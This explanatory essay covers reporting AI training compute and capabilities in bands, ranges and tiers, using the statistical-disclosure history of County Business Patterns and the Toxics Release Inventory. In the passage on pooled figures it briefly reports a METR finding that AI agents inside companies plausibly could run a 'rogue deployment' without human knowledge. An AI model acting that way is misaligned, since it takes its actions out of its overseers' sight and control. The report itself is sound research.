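# Reporting AI capabilities in bands, ranges and qualitative tiers

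## What coarse reporting is and what it is meant to protect

Coarse reporting means publishing a less precise but still true statement in place of an exact figure. For example, a firm with 437 employees might be reported as having "250 to 499 employees". Statistical offices have long done this to publish business data without exposing individual firms, as part of a family of methods they call statistical disclosure control. The problem is newer in AI. The few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier developers, hold figures on the size, cost and performance of those models. Regulators want these figures to decide which models need scrutiny, and competitors would like them too.

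The realistic alternative to a coarse figure is often no figure, because closed developers have mostly withheld details such as training compute. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety (*From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, 2026). *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of 62 AI systems, found no public compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed ones. All 35 systems with downloadable weights had an estimate, but outsiders probably made many of these, since Islam and Zaman's *What Carries Forward?* (2026) checked 41 open model entries and found adequate documentation of the final training run's compute for only two.

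### The quantities, and what a rival can infer from them

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9×10^20 FLOP, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). A model that took 2.4×10^25 FLOP would therefore need about 126,000 such chips to train in a week at full speed. In practice it would need two or three times as many, because large training runs typically get only 30 to 50% of a chip's peak speed, according to *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models. A rival can use the compute figure to estimate what the run cost and how many chips the developer could spare for it.

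Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. Tokens are the pieces of text, usually a word or part of one, that the model learns from. A rival who knows the parameter count can estimate what the model costs to run, because processing a token takes about two operations per parameter. The token count shows how much data the developer collected, bought or generated.

A developer can't really disclose these three figures separately. For standard language models,

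compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens × passes over the data.

For a model with 400 billion parameters trained in a single pass over 10 trillion tokens, the formula gives 2.4×10^25 FLOP. If the developer publishes the compute exactly but the parameters only as "100 to 500 billion", anyone can calculate that the training data came to between 8 and 40 trillion tokens. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that the size of a dataset is also a strong clue to the compute. The inference is less precise for "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, because the formula takes the parameters in use and developers may publish only the total.

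Benchmark scores are results on standard tests, such as a set of multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects. Developers publish many of them willingly. From a score alone, a rival learns little that it couldn't find out by testing the product. It can learn more from a score and a compute figure together, because performance rises fairly regularly with compute. A model that scores well above what its compute would predict was probably built with better methods or data. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) combines parameters, tokens and scores in this way, and finds that scale is still the main source of progress at the frontier. For large proprietary models, it had to use third-party estimates of the inputs, much as a rival would.

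Those estimates can be better than one might expect. Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals extend a factor of 3 either way when the developer has published the details, a factor of 10 when the estimate needs some guesswork, and a factor of about 31 when it is mostly guesswork, as with GPT-4. When nothing else is available, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. A competitor can probably do better by comparing against its own training runs.

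### Forms of coarsening

There are seven common ways to make a figure coarser.

- A band is a range with fixed edges. The EU's *Model Documentation Form*, which asks for some quantities at several levels of detail, has a box for models with 100 to 500 billion parameters.
- Rounding to an order of magnitude keeps only the power of ten: "10^24 FLOP".
- An open top band has no upper limit. On the EU form it is "more than 1 trillion parameters".
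- A tier is a level defined in words. A developer might rate a model "High" for its ability to assist cyberattacks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine companies' policies.
- A one-sided statement places the figure above or below a single value. A company that tells the European Commission its model has passed 10^25 FLOP has made one.
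- A ratio to an earlier value gives the change and leaves out the level. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* has Anthropic's compute spending growing 4x a year in November 2026, against 3x for OpenAI. Anyone who learns the level for one year can recover the others.
- A pooled figure covers several firms together. After examining Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR published one headline conclusion for all four in METR's *Progress Report* (2026): agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without human knowledge.

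Pooling is not always the safest of these, because a total doesn't protect the developers in it if two of them account for nearly all of it. Suppose four developers publish only their combined compute, 10×10^26 FLOP, of which the largest used 5.0×10^26 and the second largest 4.9×10^26. The second largest can subtract its own share and learn that the largest used at most 5.1×10^26, an estimate only 2% too high. These numbers are adapted from an example in sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of a handbook that European statistical offices use.

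Statisticians call grouping values into bands "global recoding" and using an open top band "top coding". sdcTools' *Microdata*, the handbook's chapter on individual records, warns that cutting a continuous quantity into bands very often means an "unaffordable loss of information". It also stresses that an office recodes every record, including the ones that need no protection. If every AI developer likewise reports in bands, a band reveals only the range that contains the figure. But when one developer switches from exact figures to bands in the year its growth stalls, readers can learn something from the switch itself.

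Coarsening differs from redaction, in which a developer removes a figure or passage from the public version of a document and keeps the full version for someone else. The public reader gets no range and has to trust whoever saw the original. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* addresses this by stating that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. A confidential filing gives the exact number only to the regulator, so the public learns nothing unless it leaks. A developer can combine the approaches by filing the exact figure confidentially and publishing a band.

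Coarsening also differs from adding noise. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) separates methods that deliberately put errors into the data from methods that only reduce detail, as bands do. Rounding is harder to classify, but the handbook groups it with the methods that alter data, since a rounded number such as "10^25" is false if taken literally. Readers must know the rounding rule to interpret it correctly.

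### Three audiences for one number

A regulator uses a figure to apply a rule. In the EU, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Heim and Koessler defend compute as an initial filter because it is easy to measure, available before training begins and roughly correlated with capability. They don't think it should determine which safeguards a model needs.

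The public is a looser group of researchers, customers, journalists and people whose work is in the training data. The EU's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* lists copyright holders among those it is meant to help. Most of these readers have no single rule to apply. A researcher may want to know whether a new model improved because of better techniques or a bigger budget, and *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* criticizes closed developers' documentation for leaving this question unanswerable.

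The basic difficulty with publishing capability results is that competitors want the same information as regulators and researchers, for different reasons. A regulator can receive a number privately, but nobody can publish one to researchers and keep it from competitors. Statistical offices take this for granted. sdcTools describes the typical "intruder" in business statistics as a competitor who is already well informed and reads the same free tables as everyone else.

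Not everything a rival learns does harm. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* argues that more openness about data could help new companies, which are also rivals, enter the market. On the other side is the claim, based on formal models of technology races, that rivals race harder when they know more about each other. Either way, the developer clearly has its own interest in secrecy, but that interest shouldn't be treated as the public's.

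### Two tests

For regulatory purposes, a band works as well as the exact figure, however wide it is, unless the point at which the reader's decision changes lies strictly inside it. In that case the reader can't decide. Some ranges, though, are so wide that it is hard to think of a decision they would support. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) records that the developer AI21 Labs once gave its training energy as 570,000 to 760,000 kWh and its carbon emissions as 2 to 300 tonnes. The energy range would do for most purposes, but the carbon range spans a factor of 150. By 2025 the company no longer disclosed either figure.

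The competitive signal in a disclosure is the amount by which it narrows a rival's estimate, so what the rival already knows matters as much as the published figure. The statistical definition used by Hundepool and colleagues allows for this, because it counts a disclosure only when someone learns something they did not already know. One of their rules, the prior-posterior rule, quantifies the idea. A statistical office assumes that a competitor can already estimate the smaller firms' contributions to a total to within q per cent. It withholds the total if the competitor could then use it to estimate the largest firm's contribution to within p per cent. The ratio of p to q determines which totals are safe to publish.

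The two tests conflict less than one might expect, because a regulator with a threshold only needs to know which side of it a model falls on, while a rival would like the exact score. Coarse reporting is meant to give the regulator that information without revealing the score.

### One model, reported four ways

The table shows two versions of a rival whose best guess for the 2.4×10^25 FLOP model is 2×10^25. One is unsure by a factor of 10 either way, so its range spans a factor of 100. The other is unsure by a factor of 3 either way, so its range spans a factor of 9. The last two columns show how wide each range remains after the disclosure rules out part of it. These numbers are rough because they treat a 90% interval as if it had hard edges. The 10^26 column uses the threshold in a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*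 notes.

| Published version | What it implies | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? | Rival's span, from 100 | Rival's span, from 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2.4×10^25" | 2.35 to 2.45×10^25 | Yes | No | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| "10^25", digits dropped | 10^25 to 10^26 | Yes | No | 10 | 6 |
| "10^25", nearest power of ten | 3.2×10^24 to 3.2×10^25 | Unclear | No | 10 | 5 |
| "above 10^25" | 10^25 upwards | Yes | Unclear | 20 | 6 |
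| "very large" | No fixed limits | Unclear | Unclear | 100 | 9 |

Reporting the exact figure withholds nothing and lets readers use it for any purpose, although the figure is less exact than it looks. *Measuring Training Compute*, guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, allows developers to use approximations that change the total by up to 5%, so even the second digit is uncertain.

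A developer that reports its training compute as "10^25" may have dropped the leading digits or rounded to the nearest power of ten, and the reader can't tell which from the number alone. If the developer dropped the digits, the model is over the EU threshold. If it rounded, the true figure could be 4×10^24, and the Commission can't tell whether its rules apply. Either way, a rival is left with a range of up to a factor of ten. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about 4x a year, so the rival's uncertainty could span about twenty months of progress.

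Reporting training compute as "above 10^25 FLOP" shows that a model is over the EU's 10^25 line without revealing by how much. It also shows that the model is over the EU's lower line of 10^23 FLOP, which Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) gives as part of the test for whether something is a general-purpose model. Leaving out the upper limit hides more than reporting "10^25" with the digits dropped, but only from people who knew little to begin with. The better-informed rival had already ruled out anything over 6×10^25, so it learns the same from either report.

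The width of a band also doesn't measure how much it would surprise a reader. A rival that had confidently guessed 3×10^24 would learn from "above 10^25" that its whole picture of the developer was wrong, which could matter more to it than any narrowing of the range.

"Very large" tells neither the rival nor the regulator anything useful, and it isn't clearly true. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 passed 10^26 FLOP in February 2025 and projected around 30 models above that level by the start of 2027, so by late 2026 a model at 2.4×10^25 is well behind the largest. "Above 10^25" also becomes less informative as more models pass that threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 of them by the end of 2028. With that many models, the phrase conceals a developer's position well but does very little to help a regulator find the few most powerful models.

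Heim and Koessler expect regulators to revise thresholds as algorithms improve and evidence about risk comes in. If the Commission raised its threshold to 3×10^25, the exact figure would still show whether this model exceeds it. If officials had only "10^25" or "above 10^25" on file, they would have to ask the developer.

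## County Business Patterns: how published size bands were undone by arithmetic

A band on its own doesn't show where in the range the true figure lies, but totals published next to it can narrow the range, because the hidden figures have to add up to them. County Business Patterns, an annual US Census Bureau dataset, is probably the best-documented example. It gives employment, payroll and the number of establishments (individual workplaces) for about 1,000 industries in every US county. For decades, most of its detailed employment figures were bands.

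Federal law bars the Bureau from publishing anything that would disclose the operations of an individual employer, so it must withhold many figures for small counties. The Economic Innovation Group's *A New Threat to Economic Data* uses breweries as an example. If a county has one brewery, a count of the county's brewery workers is a count of that firm's workers. If it has two, either owner can subtract their own staff from the total to get the competitor's headcount.

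### The bands and what replaced them

When the Bureau withheld an employment count, it printed a zero with a letter beside it. The letter gave the size band, according to a key from the Census Bureau:

| Letter | Employees | Letter | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0–19 | H | 2,500–4,999 |
| B | 20–99 | I | 5,000–9,999 |
| C | 100–249 | J | 10,000–24,999 |
| E | 250–499 | K | 25,000–49,999 |
| F | 500–999 | L | 50,000–99,999 |
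| G | 1,000–2,499 | M | 100,000 or more |

For bands starting at 100 employees or more, the upper limit is 2 to 2.5 times the lower limit, except in the top band, M, which has no upper limit. To use M in calculations, Eckert, Fort and colleagues had to choose one in *Imputing Missing Values in the US Census Bureau's County Business Patterns* (2020). They chose 100 million employees, at a time when the whole dataset covered about 112 million.

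They worked with banded files going back to 1975. The Census Bureau's *County Business Patterns Methodology* gives 2018 as the first year of data without the bands. The Bureau had already begun adding noise with the 2007 data, multiplying each establishment's employment and payroll by a random number before totalling the tables. It marked each published figure to show whether the noise had changed it by under 2%, 2 to 5%, or 5% or more. Until 2015 it withheld figures changed by 5% or more.

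With the 2017 data, the Bureau also stopped publishing any cell (the entry for one industry in one place) with fewer than three establishments. IMPLAN's *Accounting for Non-Disclosures, Exclusions, and Undercoverage in Employment Data*, a guide from a company that sells economic data, points out that a missing record could now mean one or two establishments, or none. The old "0–19" band had shown that the industry existed there. A year later, the Bureau replaced the remaining bands with noisy counts.

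### Rounding, blanks and computed intervals

Statisticians would describe letters A to L as recoding into bands, and M as top-coding. They have other ways to hide a cell, all with the same problem that the cells in a table add up to its totals.

Rounding replaces a figure with a nearby multiple of some base, such as 10. If an office rounds every cell separately, the table may no longer add up. For example, if three industries have 14 employees each, their counts become 10, 10 and 10, while their total of 42 becomes 40. "Controlled rounding" fixes this by rounding some cells the other way, so the counts might become 10, 10 and 20, with a total of 40.

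Primary suppression blanks the cells that would reveal a firm's data, but it is rarely enough by itself. In an example from sdcTools, a sector produces €56,600 million, two of its three subsectors produce €47,600 million and €8,002 million, and the office leaves the third blank. Anyone can subtract to find that the missing figure is €998 million. The office therefore has to blank one of the two harmless figures as well. Statisticians call this complementary or secondary suppression.

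Even when every row and column has two blanks, a reader can still narrow down the hidden numbers. In another of the handbook's examples, four blank cells form a square. The top row must add up to 7, the bottom row to 3, the left column to 6 and the right column to 4. The bottom-left cell can't exceed 3, because its row adds up to 3. The top-left cell must then be between 3 and 6 for the left column to add up to 6. The handbook calls this range the feasibility interval, and an office has to check that it is wide enough before treating the cell as protected.

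A careful reader can work out an interval anyway, so an office might as well print one. Fischetti and Salazar-González developed a method for doing so, called partial cell suppression. *Revisiting interval protection, a.k.a. partial cell suppression, for tabular data* (Castro and Via) describes it as replacing some cells with intervals that contain the true value. Intervals are also easier to compute than blanks, because their edges can move by small amounts, while blanking is a yes-or-no choice for every cell and the number of possible patterns doubles with each cell added. *A Unified Mathematical Programming Framework for different Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methods* (Salazar-González, 2002) could therefore treat interval publication as a linear program, which computers solve efficiently, whereas suppression and controlled rounding needed integer programs, which are harder to solve.

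Under partial cell suppression, the office calculates the edges of these intervals from the table itself, so that someone who does all the additions still can't estimate any one firm's figure too closely. The Census letters had the same edges in every table. An industry with 110 employees and one with 245 both got a C, regardless of what readers could work out from the surrounding figures.

### How bands narrow one another

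Suppose a county reports 1,000 manufacturing employees, of whom 520 work in industries with published counts. The other 480 work in two industries, each marked C, which means 100–249 employees. Since neither can have more than 249, each must have at least 480 − 249 = 231. This narrows the range for each industry from 150 possible values to 19 (231 to 249).

In general, if R employees remain for several banded industries, then for any one of them:

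lowest possible value = the larger of its own bottom edge and (R − the top edges of all the others)

highest possible value = the smaller of its own top edge and (R − the bottom edges of all the others)

How much this reveals depends on R. Two C bands can hold at most 498 people, and 480 is close to that limit, so both industries must be near the top of their bands. If 350 employees had remained, the same calculation would have given 101 to 249 for each industry, which is barely narrower than the band.

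Eckert and colleagues give a real example from the 2010 files. Autauga County, Alabama, had 33 employees in forestry, fishing and agricultural support, 27 of them in forestry and logging. The only other industry in the group, agricultural and forestry support, was marked with the letter A, which stood for 0 to 19 employees. Subtraction gives 6. The published counts for that year contained noise of up to 2%, which widens the answer to between 4.7 and 7.3, so the industry had 5, 6 or 7 employees.

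Every cell also belongs to more than one sum. The number of bakery workers in Mercer County, New Jersey, counts toward both the county's food manufacturing total and the state's bakery total, which in turn counts toward the national one. A band that looks safe given the county's figures alone may leave only a narrow range of possible values once someone also consults the state table.

The files also gave the number of establishments in each size class (1–4 employees, 5–9, 10–19 and so on), which the Bureau never withheld before 2017. If an industry has one establishment with 5–9 employees and another with 10–19, its total lies between 15 and 28. If the industry is also marked A, the range narrows to 15–19. Headwaters Economics' *County Business Patterns Data Compilation and Disclosure Estimation Process* describes how one group of data users estimated withheld employment for its own software.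 However, Eckert and colleagues found that the limits implied by the size classes often contradicted the employment bands, so they left the size classes out.

Even on a single AI form, training compute, parameters and tokens constrain one another in the same way, through multiplication.

### Filling in 1.5 million gaps

Doing these subtractions by hand would recover a few cells. Isserman and Westervelt (2006), in *1.5 Million Missing Numbers*, did them for the whole country. The Bureau had withheld 1.5 million employment counts from the 2002 data, about two out of every three, and an even larger share in rural areas. The researchers' method first used the totals, by industry and by place, to find the narrowest possible range for each missing count. It then chose an estimate for each one and adjusted the estimates until they satisfied millions of addition rules at once. The researchers made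 the complete dataset available online.

Eckert and colleagues later did this for every year from 1975 to 2016, a period in which the Bureau had withheld between 55 and 70% of the most detailed county figures. In most years, adding up the upper edges of all the bands gave a national total 20 to 40 million workers higher than adding up the lower edges. The researchers put the national, state and county files into one linear program to find estimates as close as possible to the middle of each band, while requiring industries to add up to their groups, counties to states, and states to the nation. A computing cluster at Yale could process all the years in a single day.

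Eckert and colleagues criticize Isserman and Westervelt's search method, simulated annealing, which makes random changes and gradually settles on a good answer. It satisfies the addition rules only approximately, and nobody has proved that it will reach a solution in this use. When Eckert and colleagues wrote their own version, it didn't reach an exact solution in reasonable time for any year they tried. Their linear program could also find misprints in the original files. In years before 2000, these misprints sometimes made it impossible for any set of numbers to fit all the bands.

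Both teams produced estimates, which do not necessarily reveal the figures the Bureau withheld. Eckert and colleagues warn that theirs fit together but may not match true employment. If a cell's possible range is still 100 to 249 after all the additions, the program picks a number near the middle, which is a guess. Economists had long used midpoints for this purpose, and the new estimates improved on them mainly by being consistent. Arithmetic really exposed only cells like Autauga's, where the totals left few possible values. The uncertainty in other cells did not protect the firms in these, and the Bureau had a duty to every employer.

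### When a total gives away the largest firm

Offices can decide whether a total is safe to publish by counting the firms in it, and the usual minimum is three. sdcTools instead recommends the p% rule, which also accounts for the firms' sizes.

The rule tests for the weakness of pooled figures described earlier, that the second-largest firm can subtract its own contribution from the total to get an upper limit on the largest. If this limit is less than p% above the truth, the total is unsafe. Writing X for the total, x₁ for the largest contribution and x₂ for the second-largest, the total is unsafe when

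X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁.

The left-hand side is simply everyone else added together. The leader is protected only by the combined size of the firms below second place.

If five AI developers used 60, 32, 4, 2 and 1 units of training compute and a regulator published the total of 99, the second-largest developer could subtract its own 32 and conclude that the largest used at most 67. That upper limit is 7 units, or 11.7%, above the true figure of 60. Under the p-percent rule, the regulator could publish the total if p is 10 but not if p is 12.

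The number of firms barely matters here. Ten more startups with 0.1 each would raise the total to 100 and the second developer's upper limit on the leader's compute to 68, still only 13% above the true figure. For the total to pass at p = 20, the developers outside the top two would need a combined compute of at least 12, and they have 7. When two companies do most of an industry's training, a published total lets the runner-up closely estimate the leader's compute.

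The runner-up may know more than the rule assumes. If it can estimate the three small developers' combined 7 to within 50%, or 3.5 to 10.5, it can place the leader between 56.5 and 63.5, within 6% of the truth. Under the stricter prior-posterior rule, which allows for such knowledge, the total would fail at p = 10 too. And if the small developers all publish their own compute, as makers of open models sometimes do, the runner-up can calculate the leader's 60 exactly. sdcTools describes the same difficulty with stock market-listed companies, which have to publish accounts. An office can't easily know how much of a total is already public.

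Even the value of p has to stay secret. If the runner-up knew that the total had passed at p = 10, it could infer that its upper limit of 67 for the leader was at least 10% too high. It could then lower that limit to 67 ÷ 1.1 = 60.9, which is within 2% of the truth. A regulator that published its safety rule for the sake of openness would undo the protection.

When an industry's total is unsafe to publish, a statistical office would normally merge the industry with a larger one. That isn't much use for frontier AI, because people weren't asking about "AI developers and cloud providers" combined. Rounding the total does help. If the regulator rounds to the nearest ten and publishes 100, the true total could be almost 105, so the runner-up's upper limit for the leader rises to 73, which is 22% too high. The rounded total is safe at p = 12, although someone who knew the small developers' figures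 could still place the leader between 56 and 66.

The regulator could also ask for a waiver, in which a firm agrees to publication despite the risk. Statistical offices sometimes do this. If only the leader signs one, the rule has to protect only the other four developers. The leader can subtract its 60 from 99 and learn that the second developer has at most 39, which is 22% above the true 32, so the exact total passes at p = 12. Waivers are impractical with thousands of breweries, but a regulator dealing with five companies could get an answer in a week, though the leader might refuse.

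### The cost of making fixed bands safe

The p% rule can also be used to test the Census letters. In 2004 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics was considering copying them for its own county employment data, where it had been leaving unsafe cells blank. Its internal study, *Evaluation of Proposed County-Level Interval Publication of ES-202 Employment Data* (2004), found that simply replacing the blanks with bands could break the rule.

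One reason is the narrowing described above. A blank cell can protect its neighbour by the full uncertainty about its value, while a banded cell's value can vary only between the band's edges. The evaluation measured a banded cell's protective capacity as the distance from its true value to the nearer edge. A cell of 245 marked C has a capacity of only 4, because 245 is 4 below the top edge, so it gives neighbouring cells almost no protection. Another reason is that a band can reveal information about the firms in its own cell. If two firms share a cell marked A and one has 12 employees, that firm knows the other has at most 7.

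The evaluation then measured how many cells would have to be banded to make the whole table safe, using Maryland data for the first quarter of 2002. Complete suppression required blanking 11.9% of 27,872 cells. Using the Census bands instead would have required banding 36.4% of them, about three times as many. The banded cells held 34.4% of employment, compared with 13.3% for the suppressed cells.

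Holding bands to the same protection standard as blanks would therefore make far more of the table vague, though each banded cell would give the reader more information than a blank does. The evaluation didn't establish which table would be more useful. Its method was a workaround built on existing software, and a better one might have needed fewer bands. The method also couldn't protect cells containing two firms, since no choice of neighbouring cells can fix that problem. Fischetti and Salazar-González proposed intervals with edges fitted to each table, which are designed to avoid the waste but give up the simple, memorable categories that make bands attractive.

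### Noise, and the order against it

Adding noise avoids much of this. If a published figure of 440 employees has noise of at most 5%, the true count is between about 419 and 463. The band for the same figure, 250–499, is more than five times as wide. Noise also makes subtraction less dangerous, because the reader no longer has exact totals to subtract from, though the Autauga example shows that some danger remains.

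In the Economic Innovation Group's article, an economist who spent nearly 17 years at the Census Bureau argues for adding noise. If a county has twenty breweries, random increases at some roughly cancel decreases at others, so the total stays close to the truth. The economist expects that without noise the Bureau would publish brewery employment only for the whole state, which would be of little help to someone thinking of opening a brewery in one county. A reader commented that such a person could learn how many workers a brewery needs by averaging over other counties. That seems right, but the average wouldn't help a local official who wants to know whether that county is losing jobs.

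On June 4, 2026, however, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned noise from all statistical products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The order makes coarsening, which includes rounding, the preferred method and allows suppression only as a last resort. The Bureau of Economic Analysis had been about to adopt noise and switched to aggregation and rounding. For County Business Patterns, the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says only that the Bureau is exploring alternatives. If the Census Bureau goes back to publishing fixed bands beside exact totals, the old subtractions will work again.

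According to the North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026), officials have defended the ban by arguing that noise undermines confidence in official figures because the advanced techniques are hard to explain. But APDU, an association of data users, predicts in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) that the ban will lead to less privacy, less usable data, or both. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, add that the order moves protection back towards the standards of the 1980 census, which the Census Bureau had judged insufficient after simulating attacks that reconstructed people's records from published tables.

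For tables that combine many firms, the critics seem to have the better argument. From 2007 to 2016, about 60% of the county entries in County Business Patterns carried noise of less than 2%, which is probably less harmful than losing the figure for almost any use. The advantage of adding noise shrinks as the number of firms falls. Among the five AI developers, the largest accounts for 61% of the total, so a 10% change to its figure moves the total by 6%, and changes to the other four figures are too small to offset that reliably.

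Random noise added to a single developer's figure does not cancel out. Suppose a model took 1.04×10^25 FLOP to train, and noise lowers the published figure by 5%, to 0.99×10^25, which puts it below the EU's 10^25 threshold even though the model is above it. A developer that filed the noisy number would be making a false statement to the regulator on the point that decides which rules apply. If the regulator held the exact number and only the public saw the noisy one, readers would see a model subject to the duties for models above the threshold despite a published figure below it, and would reasonably suspect a mistake. The statement "above 10^25 FLOP" is true and reveals less about the model's size than the noisy figure does.

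## The US Toxics Release Inventory: ranges for small releases and ratios for production

The Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of industrial pollution, uses bands mainly to reduce paperwork for factories, whereas County Business Patterns used them to keep individual firms' data confidential. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the inventory's figures under each plant's name, so the inventory is closer to AI disclosure than a table of county totals is.

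Congress created the inventory after a leak of methyl isocyanate, a pesticide ingredient, killed thousands of people at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984. A month later it emerged that the same chemical had leaked at least 28 times from a similar Union Carbide plant in West Virginia. A 1986 law requires companies to tell the public what their plants release.

### Who reports and who reads the reports

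Under EPA's *Toxic Chemical Release Inventory Reporting Forms and Instructions* (2026), a facility must report if it is in a covered industry, employs the equivalent of at least ten full-time workers and handles more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical. For most chemicals, the threshold is 25,000 pounds a year for making or processing and 10,000 pounds for other uses, such as cleaning. The facility files Form R for each chemical over the threshold. The form covers releases to air, water and land, transfers to other sites, and how much the facility recycled, burned for energy or treated.

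Even the exact figures on Form R are estimates. Facilities can calculate them from published emission factors, or by subtracting what left a process from what went in, and they don't have to take new measurements. Two significant figures are usually enough.

*Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed the inventory's users. Some hardly need the quantities. The tax authorities used the inventory to find companies that release chlorofluorocarbons, which are taxed, and a company's name on the list is a good start for that. Colorado used it to pick the state's 40 largest polluters for a pollution-reduction program, so small releases didn't matter. Other users need the quantity even when it is small. EPA uses a risk model that combines the pounds released with the chemical's toxicity and the number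 of people exposed, and residents look up plants near their homes.

### Range codes for small releases

For a release of less than 1,000 pounds, a facility can enter either a number or a letter. A means 1–10 pounds, B means 11–499 and C means 500–999. For releases of 1,000 pounds or more, it must enter a number. The bands have no gaps between them because facilities report these chemicals in whole pounds, rounding half a pound or less to zero.

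EPA warns that some public data tools replace each letter with a single figure, roughly the middle of its band. The table shows how far that figure can be from the actual amount.

| Code | Pounds released | Figure shown | Error at the bottom edge | Error at the top edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–10 | 5 | 5 times the true figure | 50% too low |
| B | 11–499 | 250 | 23 times the true figure | 50% too low |
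| C | 500–999 | 750 | 1.5 times the true figure | 25% too low |

A plant that released 12 pounds and another that released 480 can therefore both appear as 250. That figure is 238 pounds too high for the first plant, nearly 21 times what it released, and 230 pounds (48%) too low for the second. The two errors almost cancel in the combined total, which comes to 500 pounds instead of 492. A midpoint can work quite well for county or national totals and still badly mislead someone who lives next to one of the plants.

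The ranges also show change poorly. If a plant cuts its releases from 480 pounds to 12, its figure stays at 250. If another plant goes from 490 pounds to 510, a rise of 4%, its figure triples from 250 to 750. Because the letters are optional, a plant that reported "480" last year and "B" this year seems to have cut its pollution by almost half, when it may only have changed how it fills in the form.

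Substituting the geometric mean of 11 and 499, about 74, could reduce the worst errors to a factor of 6.7 in either direction. However, it would put the two plants' total at 148 pounds instead of 492. No single number both limits the worst errors and gives reliable totals, so the data tools would do better to show the range.

The ranges seem intended to reduce paperwork rather than to keep information from competitors. In 2004, EPA staff listed letting facilities use ranges on Form R as one option for cutting paperwork. Trade associations later argued that reporting took longer for chemicals without range codes. The saving is probably modest, though, since a facility needs a fair idea of its releases to know which range code applies.

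EPA bars the letters for "chemicals of special concern". These include persistent bioaccumulative toxic (PBT) chemicals, such as lead, mercury and dioxins, which remain in the environment for a long time and build up in body tissue. Since the 2024 reporting year, the ban has also covered many PFAS, a large family of synthetic chemicals. Facilities must report chemicals of special concern once they handle more than 100 or 10 pounds, depending on the chemical, or 0.1 grams for dioxins. With thresholds this low, a band of 11 to 499 pounds would hide most of what readers want to know. Facilities report dioxins in grams, to as many as seven decimal places if their data support it. The data files give all other chemicals in pounds (EPA 2024).

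### The largest amount on site

On Form R, every facility must also report the largest amount of the chemical that was on site at any one time during the year, using a code that stands for a range. The lowest band is 0–99 pounds, and the next five each span a factor of ten, up to just under 10 million pounds. Above that, the bands span smaller factors, until an open top band starts at a billion pounds. Dioxins have nine separate bands, in grams. The law requires ranges for this entry even for chemicals of special concern.

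The bands are probably precise enough for emergency planning, one of the states' uses for the inventory. A fire crew needs to know whether a building might contain 500 pounds of a solvent or 5 million, but not the exact amount. A competitor can infer something about the plant's size from the band but not much about its output, since a plant with daily deliveries can produce a lot from a small stock.

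### The production ratio

Facilities don't have to report how much of a chemical they made or used, which the EU's chemicals register, REACH, handles with tonnage bands. Without some measure of output, though, a reader can't tell whether a plant's waste fell because its processes improved or because it had fewer orders. The form therefore includes a production ratio:

production ratio = this year's output ÷ last year's output

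In an example from EPA, a factory uses toluene to paint refrigerators. It painted 10,000 last year and 12,000 this year, so it reports 1.2. Suppose its toluene waste fell from 5,000 pounds to 4,500 over the same period. Then

change in waste per refrigerator = (4,500 ÷ 5,000) ÷ 1.2 = 0.75,

which is a 25% reduction. A reader can work this out without knowing whether the factory painted 12,000 refrigerators or 12 million.

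The calculation fails if the waste figures are too coarse. If a plant reports a release as "B" in both years, the true release could have risen 45-fold or fallen by 98%. The midpoint is the same in both years, so dividing by 1.2 gives a 17% improvement per refrigerator that is purely an artifact of the range code.

The ratio also depends on what the facility counts as output. EPA gives the example of a dye maker that cleans its equipment with solvent whenever it changes color. Production rose from 15,000 pounds to 20,000, a ratio of 1.33, but the number of color changes fell from four to two. Since the solvent is only used for cleaning, the right figure is 0.5, which EPA calls an "activity ratio". Someone who mistook this for a production ratio would think the plant's output had halved. Facilities can explain their method in an optional comment box.

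The ratio shows competitors whether a facility's production rose or fell, but not how large it is. A pigment plant in another of EPA's examples reports 0.77, so anyone can see that its output fell by 23%. A rival that learns the output for one year can use the ratios to calculate the others, though rounding makes its estimates less accurate. A reported 1.2 could be anything from 1.15 to 1.25, and after five such years the rival's estimate could be as much as 24% too high or 18% too low. But facilities may report two decimal places, which reduces the error to about 2%.

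In a hypothetical AI equivalent, a developer could report the ratio of a model's training compute to its previous model's. If the previous model took 6×10^24 FLOP and the new one 2.4×10^25, the developer would report 4.0. That would help a researcher estimate how much of an improvement might be due to more compute. The European Commission couldn't use the ratio to determine whether the model is above 10^25 FLOP, because a developer that went from 10^24 to 4×10^24 would report the same ratio.

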